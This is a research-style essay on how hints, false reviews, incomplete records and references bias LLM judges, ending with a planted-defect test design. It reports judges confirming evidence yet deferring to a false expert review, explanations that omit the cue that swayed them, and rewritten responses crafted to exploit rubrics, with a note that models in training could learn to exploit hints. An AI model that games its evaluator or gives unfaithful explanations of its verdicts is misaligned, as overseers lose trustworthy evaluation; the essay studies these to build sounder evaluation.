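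An example labelled 5, the full mark, had a different effect. It changed 35–49% of the scores the same judge gave without an example, depending on the judge and the test set. It changed about 46% of GPT-4o's scores, while reordering the scoring criteria or replacing the numbers with letters changed no more than 25% on the same sets. The full-mark example gave the best or nearly the best agreement with human scores, even though it would rank as the worst addition to the prompt if every change were counted as bias.

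A full-mark answer shows the judge what a good answer contains, so much of that movement was probably justified. The experiment can't separate the effect of an answer's content from the effect of its score, because every example had a score. The examples also differed in source, since the full-mark answers came from the original test sets, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote the weaker ones on request.

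Even a score that the judge has just written can affect the next one. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) had GPT-4 rate summaries on four qualities in a single reply. Its scores for coherence and factual consistency correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts. The earlier score could have influenced the later one, or GPT-4 could be poor at distinguishing the two qualities. But moving coherence from first to last place in the reply lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's agreement with the experts on coherence from 0.400 to 0.368 (Kendall's tau, a rank correlation), which suggests that the order itself does some harm.

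These models are long outdated, but many prompts still ask for several scores at once. A hint about the wrong dose should lower the drug summary's accuracy score. If the judge then rates clarity in the same reply, the low accuracy score could lower the clarity score too, even though the summary is easy to read. Scoring each quality in a separate call, and showing the hint only where it applies, would avoid this.

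### A false review against the judge's own evidence

None of these experiments gave the judge a written claim that it could check. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the case of a wrong hint. It tested judges that can run code, query databases and open web pages to find out whether an AI agent completed its task. The roughly 980 tasks covered databases, file management, web research, command-line work and fixing software bugs. Automatic checks established the correct verdicts.

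Each judge evaluated a task three times, and the majority result became its verdict. It then evaluated the task three more times with an added sentence stating that a domain expert had already reviewed the work. The expert had supposedly found unmet requirements if the judge had passed the work, or found all requirements met if the judge had failed it. The added review was therefore true only when the judge had been wrong.

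| Judge | Accuracy without the review | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Accuracy with the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 38% | 65% | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 11% | 33% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 72.1% | 24% | 46% | 67.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 70.5% | 28% | 42% | 62.8% |

Opus, the most accurate judge without the review, was also the easiest to mislead with it. If someone supplied the false reviews only where Opus had been right, its accuracy would fall to 47.0%. The results also varied widely between types of task. Sonnet changed only 3% of its correct verdicts on software bugs, while Qwen3 changed 77% on database tasks, though that sample was small (36 of 47 verdicts).

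All four judges were more likely to abandon a wrong verdict than a correct one. Either the evidence they gathered helped protect their correct verdicts, or their wrong verdicts were less certain to begin with. They still abandoned correct verdicts too often. The review always contradicted the judges, which were right about three quarters of the time, so the review was right in only about a quarter of cases. A judge with this information should have ignored the review almost entirely.

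On four of the five task types, a review that falsely reported failure overturned more correct verdicts than one that falsely reported success. The figures were 61% and 34% for database tasks, and 53% and 14% for web research. Software bugs were the exception, at 21% and 36%. Comparison hints mostly list defects, so they push toward a verdict of failure, the direction in which these judges were usually easier to sway.

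### Which wordings pull hardest

Brown and colleagues also varied the added sentence, using Sonnet 4.6 and 138 failed attempts at a task. The judge marked each of seven or nine types of error as present or absent, and the added sentence named all of them. They measured how often the judge marked a type as present after reading the sentence, counting only the types it hadn't marked as present on its own.

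| What changed | Wording | Additional errors marked |
|---|---|---|
| Claim or request | States that the errors are present | 65% |
| | Reports them and asks the judge to verify | 22% |
| Claimed source | Domain expert | 80% |
| | Nobody named | 62% |
| | Automated checker | 54% |
| | Earlier language-model judge | 38% |
| Confidence | "Definitely" | 62% |
| | "Likely" | 41% |
| | "Possibly" | 22% |

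The attempts had failed, and some of the additional errors may have been real, so these percentages don't measure false alarms. But each wording was tested on the same attempts, so the added sentence must have caused the differences between wordings. A sentence that named a source but claimed nothing had about as much effect as an irrelevant sentence of the same length. The claim causes most of the effect, and the source and tone strengthen or weaken it.

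This supports presenting uncertain points as questions and describing an automated critique as automated, since calling it an expert review would make the judge more likely to accept its errors. The position in the prompt also matters. The strongest wording reached 77% in the system prompt, which holds the standing instructions, and 43% when inserted into the record of the agent's work, which the judge reads as it investigates.

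A remark from an unnamed person who had only skimmed the work and thought it might be incomplete still overturned 11% of correct verdicts on average, compared with 31% for the confident expert review. A label such as "unverified" therefore reduces the effect of a wrong hint but doesn't eliminate it.

Unlike all of these sentences, a comparison hint that has passed the checks cites a particular passage and contains no overall verdict. Nobody has tested whether these differences make a wrong hint easier to reject.

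### Checking a claim and following it anyway

Telling a judge to verify the hint may not prevent anchoring, because judges didn't always base their verdicts on what they had verified. In one database task, Sonnet, which had seen a false review, and its counterpart, which had not, both confirmed that the agent had correctly moved all 200 customer records. Sonnet then wrote that it would defer to the expert reviewer and failed the work.

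Brown and colleagues had three models, including Opus 4.7 itself, vote on the cause of each such error. In about 67% of Sonnet's errors and 75% of Opus's, the judge had reached the right conclusion and then dropped it to agree with the review. In the remaining cases, judges invented evidence or stopped looking too early, which was more common with Qwen3 and GPT-OSS.

Some judges reported the same facts but weighed them differently. In one web-research task, the agent had to find five musical instruments in a museum. It called one of them a huqin, the name of a family of instruments, but the museum labels it an erhu, a member of that family. The judge considered this close enough when it had no review, but when given a review that reported failure, it found the same fact on the same pages and called the agent's answer a factual error. This change is hard to catch because every statement in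 the judge's explanation is true.

The two Claude judges gave way slightly more often in runs with more steps, and so more checking, while the other two judges gave way less often. The researchers didn't control the number of steps, though, and harder tasks may both take more steps and leave more room for doubt.

A similar gap appears outside judging. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) separately measured whether models could recognise a wrong answer and whether they would use it when it came from a tool or another source. On logic problems, some models that had correctly rejected a proposed answer still adopted it 93–100% of the time. On arithmetic, the models gave their own initial answers only 0.20 to 0.65 of the weight that Bayes' rule would.

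They also found that wrong answers swayed a model more when they already seemed plausible to it, so a model was especially vulnerable to mistakes it tended to make itself. If the same model writes the comparison critique and scores the output, errors in the critique are likely to be of this kind. Using a different model to write the critique, or at least to check its claims, should reduce the risk.

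Brown and colleagues tried several remedies with Sonnet. The best was a single instruction not to defer to any stated verdict, which cut the share of correct verdicts overturned from 18% to 5% but also cut the share of wrong verdicts corrected from 30% to 12%. When the judge had to cite evidence for each requirement, it still overturned 16% of correct verdicts. The researchers knew what kind of false review they were defending against, so these remedies may work less well against other kinds.

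### Explanations that leave out the cue

A judge's explanation does not reliably show whether something in the prompt influenced its choice. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose between two answers or two stories, with invented labels for who wrote each one and when, and then swapped the labels. On factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when its label dated it to 2025 and the other to 1950, and 42% when the dates were reversed. None of the explanations mentioned the labels, and they instead cited qualities such as clarity and completeness.

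*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up with six judges, found some exceptions. On factual questions, Gemma 3 27B mentioned the dates in 46% of its explanations and Qwen3 235B in 57%. Swapping the dates still moved their choices by 37 and 32 points, so mentioning the dates didn't stop them from having an effect. For stories, the same two models mentioned the dates in 0% and 5% of cases, although their choices moved almost as much. Claude 3 Haiku never mentioned the dates for stories, but swapping them moved its choices by 71 points.

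These judges gave only a brief reason for each choice, and a longer explanation might have revealed more. Judges shown false expert reviews sometimes said openly that they were deferring. A mention of the hint is therefore useful evidence of its influence, but a judge may also be influenced without mentioning it. Comparing scores with and without the hint is a more dependable check.

### When a judge should move further

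*Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers* (Preiss and Yang, 2026) tested supplying correct scores, whereas most of the information supplied in the studies above was wrong or worthless. Specialists had rated 98 health research papers from 1 to 4. Three language models reviewed the papers first without the specialists' scores and then with the rounded score in the prompt. The share of correct scores rose in all seven main setups, from 63.9% to 84.4% for Llama 3.1 405B and from 49.0% to 55.1% in the setup that improved least.

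A judge should give a perfectly accurate score a weight of 1, so these judges moved too little. In the setup that the researchers analysed most closely, supplying the correct score fixed only 31 of 68 scores that had been too low and 38 of 82 that had been too high. In another test, they supplied each of the four possible scores in turn, and the models' final scores matched the supplied one 31.89% of the time. This pull was modest, since a judge that ignored the supplied score would have matched it 25% of the time.

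The judges could not verify that a supplied score was correct, just as those in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* could not detect that theirs was random. That paper also notes that earlier scores can help human raters whose own ratings are noisy. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* deliberately used scored examples to anchor the judge's scale. A judge's tendency to follow material in the prompt helps or harms depending on the quality of that material.

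The effect of a hint also depends on the judge. Kawada and Kellis found that the same evidence can improve a weak model's answers and worsen a strong model's. The formula for the best weight gives the same result, since a judge with low variance gains less from a noisy hint. A team that upgrades its judge therefore can't assume that hints that helped the old one will help the new one.

False reviews also occasionally prompted better work. In one case, a judge had accepted an agent's claim that a film was on a director's list of favourites, because the website blocked access. After reading a review that reported failure, the judge found the list in an archived copy of the page and saw that the film wasn't on it. About a third of the corrections in Brown and colleagues' study came from new checks like this one. Most of the others came from deferring to a review that happened to be right, or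 from reinterpreting evidence the judge already had.

A model can likewise give the correct score without the right reasons. When Preiss and Yang's models raised a score that had been too low, their reviews also put more emphasis on the paper's strengths. The models had more trouble justifying the change when they lowered a score that had been too high. Even when the new score matched the specialists', the reviews missed most of the specialists' criticisms. Their coverage was 0.24 on a scale where 1 means full coverage, compared with 0.20 for reviews whose scores stayed too high.

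## Which defects a hinted judge misses

Even an accurate hint can make a judge overlook other defects. The hint for the drug-trial summary lists the wrong dose but not the missing side effect or the overstated benefit. If the judge finds these two defects less often with the hint than without it, the hint has made it miss defects it would otherwise have found.

The comparison with unhinted scoring matters because judges miss many defects even without a hint. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026) had a language model check requirements documents and found that the model was highly unreliable at detecting incomplete requirements and almost never detected incorrect ones. If a judge never notices the missing side effect when it scores without a hint, a hint about the dose can't be what makes the judge miss it.

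### Stopping early, or trusting the list to be complete

There are two plausible ways for a true hint to hide other defects:

- The judge stops early. It looks for the listed defect, finds it and treats the job as done.
- The judge trusts the list to be complete. It assumes that someone checked everything else and found nothing wrong.

Both explanations are hypotheses, because no study has distinguished between them for comparison critiques. Correcting the dose but leaving the old hint in the prompt would help tell them apart. A judge that stops after finding a defect should keep looking, since it would not have found one yet, while a judge that trusts the list might pass the summary because the only listed defect is gone.

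After finding one target in an image, people stop looking too early and become worse at finding the rest. Researchers have seen this in radiology, baggage screening and the laboratory. *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (2026) tested for the same error in a Claude model and GPT-5.5 by having them count targets in pictures. Neither model undercounted, even in crowded pictures, and both wrote more reasoning as the number of targets grew. This result may not apply to a judge asked for a score, because only the counting task told the models to keep looking.

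The evidence from text is mixed. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had language models decide whether code samples contained a security flaw. Each sample came in a vulnerable version and a repaired one, and some prompts included notes from a code-analysis program. In one condition, the notes were true but concerned weaknesses away from the flaw. This is the closest available test of a true hint about a problem other than the one being judged. Accuracy was unchanged to two decimal places with one model and rose by 0.01 with the other.

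That is somewhat reassuring, but the figures combine both versions of the code, so a drop in false alarms could offset a drop in detected flaws. The notes also described possible weaknesses, and confirming a possible weakness is less conclusive than confirming a wrong dose.

A small pilot in the same study suggests the opposite. The model judged both versions correctly for 10 of 30 pairs without notes, and for 11 with the notes given as plain facts. When the notes became a checklist, the number fell to 5 or 6, because the model declared more code safe once it had dealt with every item. With only 30 pairs this is weak evidence, but it is what one would expect if the model treats completing the checklist as completing the inspection.

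A judge might also take a hint that names one defect to mean that there is only one. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, tested an explicit version of this with 123 short passages, each containing three to seven language errors. The prompt gave an exact error count that was either two too high or two too low. Raising the stated count by four, from the low number to the high one, raised the counts reported by two GPT and two Claude models by 3.3 to 3.7. The counts from two Gemini models barely changed, but they were two to three errors too low regardless of the prompt.

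Telling a judge that a passage has fewer errors than it does can suppress real findings. In one passage with four errors, Claude Haiku 4.5 reported 11 when given no number and two when given the low number. Many of the suppressed findings were probably wrong. For GPT-4o, a measure that rewards accurate findings more than complete ones rose from 0.36 to 0.44 with the low number. If judges drop their least certain findings first, they would be more likely to omit an arguable defect, such as an overstated conclusion, than a plain factual error. However, a hint that lists one defect doesn't state a total, so its effect should be weaker than in this experiment.

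### An amendment record with half its links removed

*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that judges take missing information as a sign that nothing is wrong. The study tested whether a judge notices when an answer cites a Request for Comments (RFC), one of the numbered papers that define how the internet works, that a newer RFC has replaced. The publisher keeps an exact list of which RFC replaced which, so nobody had to label the answers by hand.

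In one example, RFC 6312 appeared in July 2011, and RFC 6342 replaced it a month later with the same title and abstract. The judge reads an answer that cites RFC 6312, along with the question of which document specifies the topic as of October 2026. It also sees the titles, dates and abstracts of both RFCs. The researchers removed any sentence in the abstracts that stated the replacement, so the judge normally has to infer it.

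For each of 48 replacements, the test has one wrong answer and three correct ones:

- The wrong answer cites the replaced document.
- One correct answer cites the newer document.
- Another cites the old document, but the question asks about a date before its replacement existed.
- The last cites an older document that a newer one has updated without replacing it. It comes from a different pair of RFCs, and Shah and colleagues call it a decoy.

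The correct answers help identify judges that object to anything old. In a pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of the 48 wrong answers, but it also objected to 43 of the 48 answers that were correct on their date.

A wrong answer counted as caught only if the judge gave the replacement as its reason. When the prompt included a correct line from the amendment record, each of the four judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 wrong answers. A simple lookup in the record would have caught all 48, so this result shows little about the judges.

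The researchers then removed half of the links from the record. For those 24 replacements, the record now listed the old document as "in force", although both abstracts were still in the prompt. This table shows how many of the 24 wrong answers each judge caught:

| Judge | Texts only | Record: "in force" | Record: "no replacement recorded" | Record labelled an unverified note | Record with a warning |
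|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the "in force" line than with the texts alone, and none caught a replacement that it had missed without the line. In almost all the misses, the judge passed the answer without raising any issue. Gemini missed two replacements even though the newer document's title made the replacement clear, as in "Reclassification of RFC 1142 to Historic".

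The catch rate also dropped when Shah and colleagues removed a different random half of the links. Across the 36 replacements affected in either round, it fell by 81 percentage points for Gemini, 61 for both GPT-5.5 and Gemma, and 31 for Claude. Those figures are too uncertain to rank the judges. In the pilot, which removed other links, Claude still made 10 of its 11 catches.

### Wording, standing and warnings

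The last three columns of the table show whether presenting the same incomplete record differently helped. "No replacement recorded" is true, unlike "in force", but it helped judges catch few of the defects they had missed, and none of the changes was statistically significant. An incomplete record can therefore cause judges to miss a defect even if it contains nothing false.

Labelling the line as an unverified note from an automated tagger worked much better, as did warning that the record omitted some replacements. Each change brought GPT-5.5 and Claude back to the level they had reached with the texts alone, and Gemini most of the way. The improvement was statistically significant for Gemini and GPT-5.5. Claude had lost only eight catches, too few for a clear result. Gemma stayed far below its earlier level in both cases.

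As the catches returned, so did false alarms. This table shows how many of the 48 decoys each judge wrongly reported as replaced:

| Judge | Texts only | "In force" | Unverified note | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The record was right about every decoy, so a judge that weighed it against the texts case by case would have had no reason to report more decoys. Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude seem to have stopped following the record and followed the texts instead. Some of these false alarms are debatable, because a few decoys are old versions of a protocol that a reader might reasonably consider outdated.

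The texts-only results also depended on how similar the documents looked. When the old and new titles nearly matched, Claude caught 30 of 33 replacements and Gemma caught 29, but when the titles differed, Claude caught 7 of 15 and Gemma caught 2. Warning the judge that a record or hint is incomplete can at best help it find the defects it would have found without one, and those may be few when the defects are hard to see.

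### Unnoticed or unreported

A judge that passes a bad answer without comment may have missed the problem, or may have detected it and still followed the record. To explore this, Shah and colleagues added a reason the judge could select when the record and the evidence disagree. Gemini selected it for 14 of the 24 wrong answers, Gemma for three, GPT-5.5 for two and Claude for none. Gemini may therefore have been detecting many of the conflicts before the option was added, though the option may also have prompted it to look for them.

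The reply format can hide errors that a judge has noticed. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a judge that reviewed 220 conversations with a live agent that takes food and drink orders. The judge could score only three qualities: understanding the customer's intent, using the brand's tone of voice and personalising the service. In 114 conversations, its free-text notes described errors in the contents of the order or in how the agent confirmed it. The form had no category for either, and the judge marked 113 of the 114 as brand-voice problems. None of these problems made a conversation fail, because the pass-or-fail check didn't use the judge's scores.

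The same could happen to the drug summary if the scoring form covers accuracy and clarity but not completeness. The judge might mention the missing side effect in its reasoning but have no category in which to mark the summary down for it. A hint wouldn't be the cause of the unchanged score, so anyone measuring missed defects needs to read the judge's comments as well as its scores.

### From amendment records to critiques

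The amendment-record result supports the idea that judges trust a list to be complete, but it applies only partly to comparison critiques. An amendment record implies a status for every document it covers, so a judge can reasonably treat a document as valid if the record shows no replacement, unless something suggests that the record has gaps. A critique that mentions a wrong dose doesn't imply anything about whether the side effects are described correctly.

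The record line also answered the exact question the judge had to decide, whereas a hint about the dose leaves the question of side effects open. Each wrong answer had only one error, which the record left out, so the judge had no listed defect to confirm. The experiment therefore can't show whether judges stop looking for other defects after confirming a listed one.

These differences suggest that a hint causes a smaller loss than the damaged record, but the hint's wording can make the difference smaller. A hint that ends with "otherwise accurate", or is presented as the result of a full review, works much like a record. The finished hint in the drug example warns that the check did not cover everything. The recoveries in Shah and colleagues' test give some support for including that warning, although the warning in their test was more specific, stating what the record omitted and what could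 follow from that.

A hint may be riskier when finding a defect takes more reading. The RFC judges had two short abstracts to check, and Gemini and GPT-5.5 caught nearly every replacement when they relied on those abstracts. Finding an omitted side effect may require reading a long trial report, so skipping the search would save a judge more work.

### What rubrics and references hide

A rubric, or list of scoring criteria, can have the same effect as an incomplete hint by drawing the judge's attention to what it lists. *Curse of Knowledge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested both rubrics and reference answers, which show the judge what a good response looks like. The tests used 1,056 pairs of better and worse responses and six judges from 2024 and 2025.

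On ordinary responses, references raised the accuracy of all six judges, by 0.6 to 4.7 percentage points. Rubrics helped five of the six, by up to 3.3 points. The researchers then had another model rewrite the worse responses to take advantage of the reference or the rubric. On these rewritten responses, every judge was less accurate with the reference or rubric than without it, by up to 4.5 points with references and 2.2 with rubrics.

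A second set of tests targeted specific weaknesses. In creative writing, an attack counted as successful if the rewritten text scored at least half a point higher than the original. One attack exploited qualities that the rubric left out. Two others made the text resemble the reference, either in its format or in its approach to the task. These are the success rates, next to the rate for texts that nobody had attacked:

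| Judge | No attack | Exploits gaps in the rubric | Resembles the reference's format | Resembles the reference's approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 4% | 15% | 12% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 15% | 27% | 19% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 15% | 20% | 44% |
| QwQ 32B | 19% | 29% | 28% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8% | 18% | 22% | 53% |

Gaps in the rubric added 8 to 12 percentage points compared with unattacked texts, and resembling the reference's approach added 15 to 45. In role-playing, where judges deducted points for specific faults, the rubric effect disappeared for the three general models. For QwQ and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before answering, the rate still rose from 15% to 30% and from 13% to 25%, respectively.

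The creative writing figures need some caution because there was no correct score to compare them with, and some rewritten texts may have been better. The mathematics test is firmer evidence of missed defects. An attack counted as successful only if the judge had located the error in a solution before the rewrite but not afterwards. Copying the reference's format achieved this in 27–55% of cases, compared with 8–27% without an attack. For GPT-4o mini, the rate rose from 8% to 55%.

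A comparison hint contains no reference answer, but the judge could end up treating its list of defects as a rubric. A judge that looks only for wrong numbers after reading about the dose would miss the same kinds of defects as one whose rubric mentions only numbers. Most summaries aren't written to exploit a hint, so the loss would probably be smaller than under attack, except in reinforcement learning, where the model in training could learn to exploit the hint.

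Li and colleagues also found a limit on how many defects a judge reports at once. In role-playing dialogues with up to 20 known defects, judges that assessed all the criteria together found no more than about 15. Assessing one criterion at a time removed this limit, but the judges then reported one or two defects even where there were none. The limit wouldn't explain a missed side effect in a summary with only three defects.

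### Correct references and questions the judge can't answer

A correct and complete reference can help a judge find defects it would otherwise miss. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, collected 1,200 answers to questions in mathematics, reasoning, business and finance. Human analysts marked an answer wrong if any part of it was wrong. Five judges then graded single answers with no reference, with a reference they had written themselves, or with one written by a person.

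The table gives their agreement with the analysts as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for full agreement and 0 for agreement by chance. The last three columns cover only questions that the judge had answered incorrectly when it tried them itself:

| Judge | All questions, no reference | All questions, human reference | Judge was wrong, no reference | Judge was wrong, own reference | Judge was wrong, human reference |
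|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Phi 4 | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

Human references helped all five judges, mostly on questions they couldn't answer themselves. With a human reference, even the small Qwen model agreed with the analysts more than GPT-4o did with its own reference (0.63 against 0.52). A judge's own reference was much less useful on questions the judge had got wrong, because the reference repeated the mistake.

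The reference had to be correct. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, its references worked about as well as human ones once people had confirmed them. Agreement on these questions was 0.46 without a reference and 0.50 with an unrelated reference from another question. It fell to 0.21 when the reference had been edited to contain an error.

These gains support giving a judge correct information, but they don't show that a short hint is enough. The human references contained the final answer and every step toward it, so an error anywhere in the response would conflict with something in the reference. A hint about the dose covers only the dose. A full reference for the drug summary would be an expert's summary that includes the side effect and describes the benefit modestly.

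### References that contradict what the judge believes

Judges don't always follow the material in the prompt. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced the correct reference answers to factual questions with wrong ones and asked 13 judges to grade answers against them. An answer that matched the wrong reference should therefore have counted as correct. The wrong reference was either a random name or term of the same type, or a plausible alternative. On SciQ, a set of science questions, accuracy fell by these amounts:

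| Judge | Random replacement | Plausible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59.8 points | 13.2 points |
| Qwen3 30B | 49.3 points | 19.1 points |
| GPT-4o | 48.7 points | 22.0 points |
| Qwen3 30B with reasoning | 13.8 points | 3.5 points |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 points | 1.3 points |

Judges mostly failed by rejecting answers that matched the substituted reference. The gap nearly vanished when the wrong reference matched the judge's own belief, so judges could follow the instruction in principle. The gap was larger when the replacement was a famous person than when it was an obscure one, and smaller for facts that change quickly, where a model's beliefs are less settled.

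Prompting only partly helped GPT-4o. Firmer instructions cut its loss with random replacements from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Step-by-step reasoning increased that loss to 66.2 points but reduced the loss with plausible replacements. Lee and colleagues regard the problem as a fundamental limitation of language-model judges, but that seems too strong because GPT-5 lost less than three points on each of the four question sets.

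Ignoring the reference was a mistake in this test only because the instructions required the judge to follow it. In ordinary use, it is useful for a judge to reject an absurd reference. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges sometimes rightly overruled a wrong reference, although most of the "correct" grades given despite a wrong reference were errors.

### Why judges both over-rely and under-rely

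The same type of model can thus follow an incomplete record despite contrary evidence, yet reject a reference it has been told to follow. Wrong references misled judges on finance and mathematics questions but often failed to sway them on science questions.

The judge's existing confidence probably explains part of this. A model may have learned a common scientific fact in training, which makes it more likely to reject a wrong reference. It is less likely to have learned the correct accounting treatment of a particular lease, so it is more likely to miss a carefully edited mistake.

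Confidence can't be the whole explanation, though, because Gemini caught 23 of 24 replacements from the texts alone but only one with the record in view. The difference may be in when the judge forms its belief. It can recall a known fact as soon as it reads the question, but it has to compare two abstracts to discover that one RFC replaced another, and a line from the record may make that comparison seem unnecessary. The judge would then rely on the hint without having formed a belief of its own. This is only a hypothesis, and Gemini's frequent use of the conflict option counts against it if Gemini was comparing the texts all along.

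It also matters whether a hint falsely reassures the judge or falsely warns it. Liu and Gao compared false notes that a safety check existed in the code (false assurances) with false notes that one was missing (false alarms). DeepSeek's deepseek-chat disputed the false alarms in 80% of its answers but the false assurances in only 28%. Compared with true notes about the same code, false assurances lowered its detection of real flaws from 75% to 64%. False alarms raised its accuracy on repaired code from 67% to 79%, because it looked for the missing check and found it. Across seven other models, the average effect was in the same direction, and false assurances significantly reduced detection in four.

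The model could usually check assurances when told to. In a separate call that asked only for verification, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. The model seems to start searching when told that something is missing and to stop when told that all is well. Liu and Gao interpret the answers this way but point out that their study doesn't prove it.

This appears to conflict with Brown and colleagues' finding that false expert reviews usually did more damage when they reported failure than when they reported success. But those reviews gave an overall verdict on an agent's work, while Liu and Gao's notes pointed to particular lines of code. A judge can look in the code for a supposedly missing check more easily than it can refute a general claim that the work falls short.

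If this pattern holds for hints, the defect a hint lists is less risky than any impression it may give that the rest of the summary is sound. The judge is likely to check a specific warning such as "The first sentence gives the dose as 100 mg" but to accept an implied assurance about the rest.

### The side effect and the overstated conclusion

Of the two unlisted defects, the judge is probably more likely to miss the missing side effect. Nothing in the summary points to it, and the judge can't get the details of this trial from its training. It has to search the report for side effects, and a hint could cut that search short.

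A judge can at least see the overstated conclusion. On reading that a modest benefit "proves" the drug works, it may use general knowledge to flag the claim, much as judges resisted references that contradicted familiar facts. But it also has to decide whether the wording goes too far, and it may leave a doubtful point unreported when the hint already gives an obvious error. It could also treat the problem as one of tone and record it under style.

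The general warning about doses, side effects and benefits covers both defects. Liu and Gao's checklist pilot is still a reason for caution, because a judge may check only the items on a list even when the list is longer.

A hinted judge may miss defects and still give the same score as an expert. Suppose an expert would deduct five points for the dose error and one for each of the other two defects, giving the summary 3 out of 10. A hinted judge that finds only the dose error but deducts seven points for it also gives a 3. Someone who revises the summary using that judge's critique would correct the dose but still leave out the side effect. If the judge then finds nothing else wrong, it gives the revised summary 10 out of 10, although the expert would give it 8.

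## Testing a hinted judge and choosing safeguards

A hinted judge can give the same score as an expert and still miss two of a summary's three defects, so a test has to count the defects the judge finds as well as compare scores. The easiest way to know which defects an output has is to plant them. In the test below, each output has two planted defects, and the hint lists only one.

### Planting the defects

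The test starts with summaries that a careful person has found correct and adds two defects to each, such as a wrong dose and a missing side effect. A realistic hint comes from comparing the flawed summary with a copy that has only the missing side effect. The dose is then the only difference, so the critique will probably mention nothing else. For other summaries, the copy has only the wrong dose, so that the hint mentions the omission instead. Otherwise the test would show only whether hints about numbers make the judge miss omissions.

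The defects shouldn't be too hard to find. If a judge hardly ever finds a defect without a hint, the test can't detect a loss caused by the hint. *EngTrace* (2025) planted defects in 120 correct engineering solutions, half of them one-digit slips and half misstated rules or formulas. The four judges labelled at most about a third of the misstated rules as errors. A small pilot should therefore come first, to check that the judge finds enough of the defects without a hint.

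The answer key also needs checking. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (Xue, 2026) describes a mistake in an earlier version of its own test, in which models audited trading records. Some records already broke one of the stated rules, and changing one more field made them break a second. The key listed only the first, so a model that correctly reported the second was marked as raising a false alarm. Similarly, changing a daily dose to 100 mg could make a later sentence about the total amount wrong. Some prompts in the earlier version of the trading test also said that exactly one step had a defect, which gives a judge a reason to stop after finding one.

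Xue then tested matched records with zero, one and two defects. Even without a hint, adding a second defect made the models less likely to report the original one in five of six comparisons, with a median drop of 27 percentage points. A test of a hint therefore needs an unhinted score for the summary with both defects, or it will attribute to the hint a drop that the second defect caused.

### Five prompts for each summary

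The judge scores each summary in five separate calls:

| Prompt | Defects in the summary | What the judge reads besides the task |
|---|---|---|
| No hint | Both | Nothing |
| True hint | Both | The hint about the listed defect |
| Repaired defect | Only the unlisted one | The same hint, now out of date |
| Unrelated hint | Both | A hint written for a summary of another trial |
| Neutral text | Both | A text of the same length that criticises nothing |

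The judge also needs to score the repaired summary without the hint. The repaired summary has one fewer defect, so its score should be higher than the original's anyway. Only comparing the repaired summary's scores with and without the old hint shows the hint's effect.

Comparing the true hint with no hint gives the overall effect, which is what a team needs to know before using hints. The other contrasts help explain it:

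- **Neutral text against no hint** gives the effect of a longer prompt.
- **Unrelated hint against neutral text** gives the effect of reading criticism that doesn't apply to this summary.
- **True hint against unrelated hint** gives the effect of information about this summary in particular.
- **Repaired summary with and without the old hint** gives the anchoring, because the old hint no longer has any value as evidence.

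*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* used scored examples from an unrelated category as a similar control. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* had no such control, and acknowledges that it would have needed a matching prompt with an irrelevant number to separate the effect of the earlier score from the effect of the surrounding text.

The repaired summary also helps show whether the judge misses the side effect because it stops early or because it relies on the list. If the judge misses the side effect just as often when the dose is correct, it is more likely relying on the list.

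### What counts as a catch

A judge should get credit for catching a defect only if it names the right one. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had eight models review 265 real code changes that had introduced security flaws into software such as Firefox and OpenSSL. In 68% of the misses, the model flagged a file that contained the flaw but described a different problem.

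Each change also had a repaired version. Counting any report about the right file as a catch would have credited the models with a catch in about three in four reviews of the repaired versions, where the flaw was gone. To avoid this, a grading model first wrote down how the flaw differed from similar ones, then checked whether a finding matched it, and then checked that the flaw was present in the code under review. By the same standard, "the summary gives 100 mg instead of 10 mg" counts as a catch, but "the dosage information is unclear" does not.

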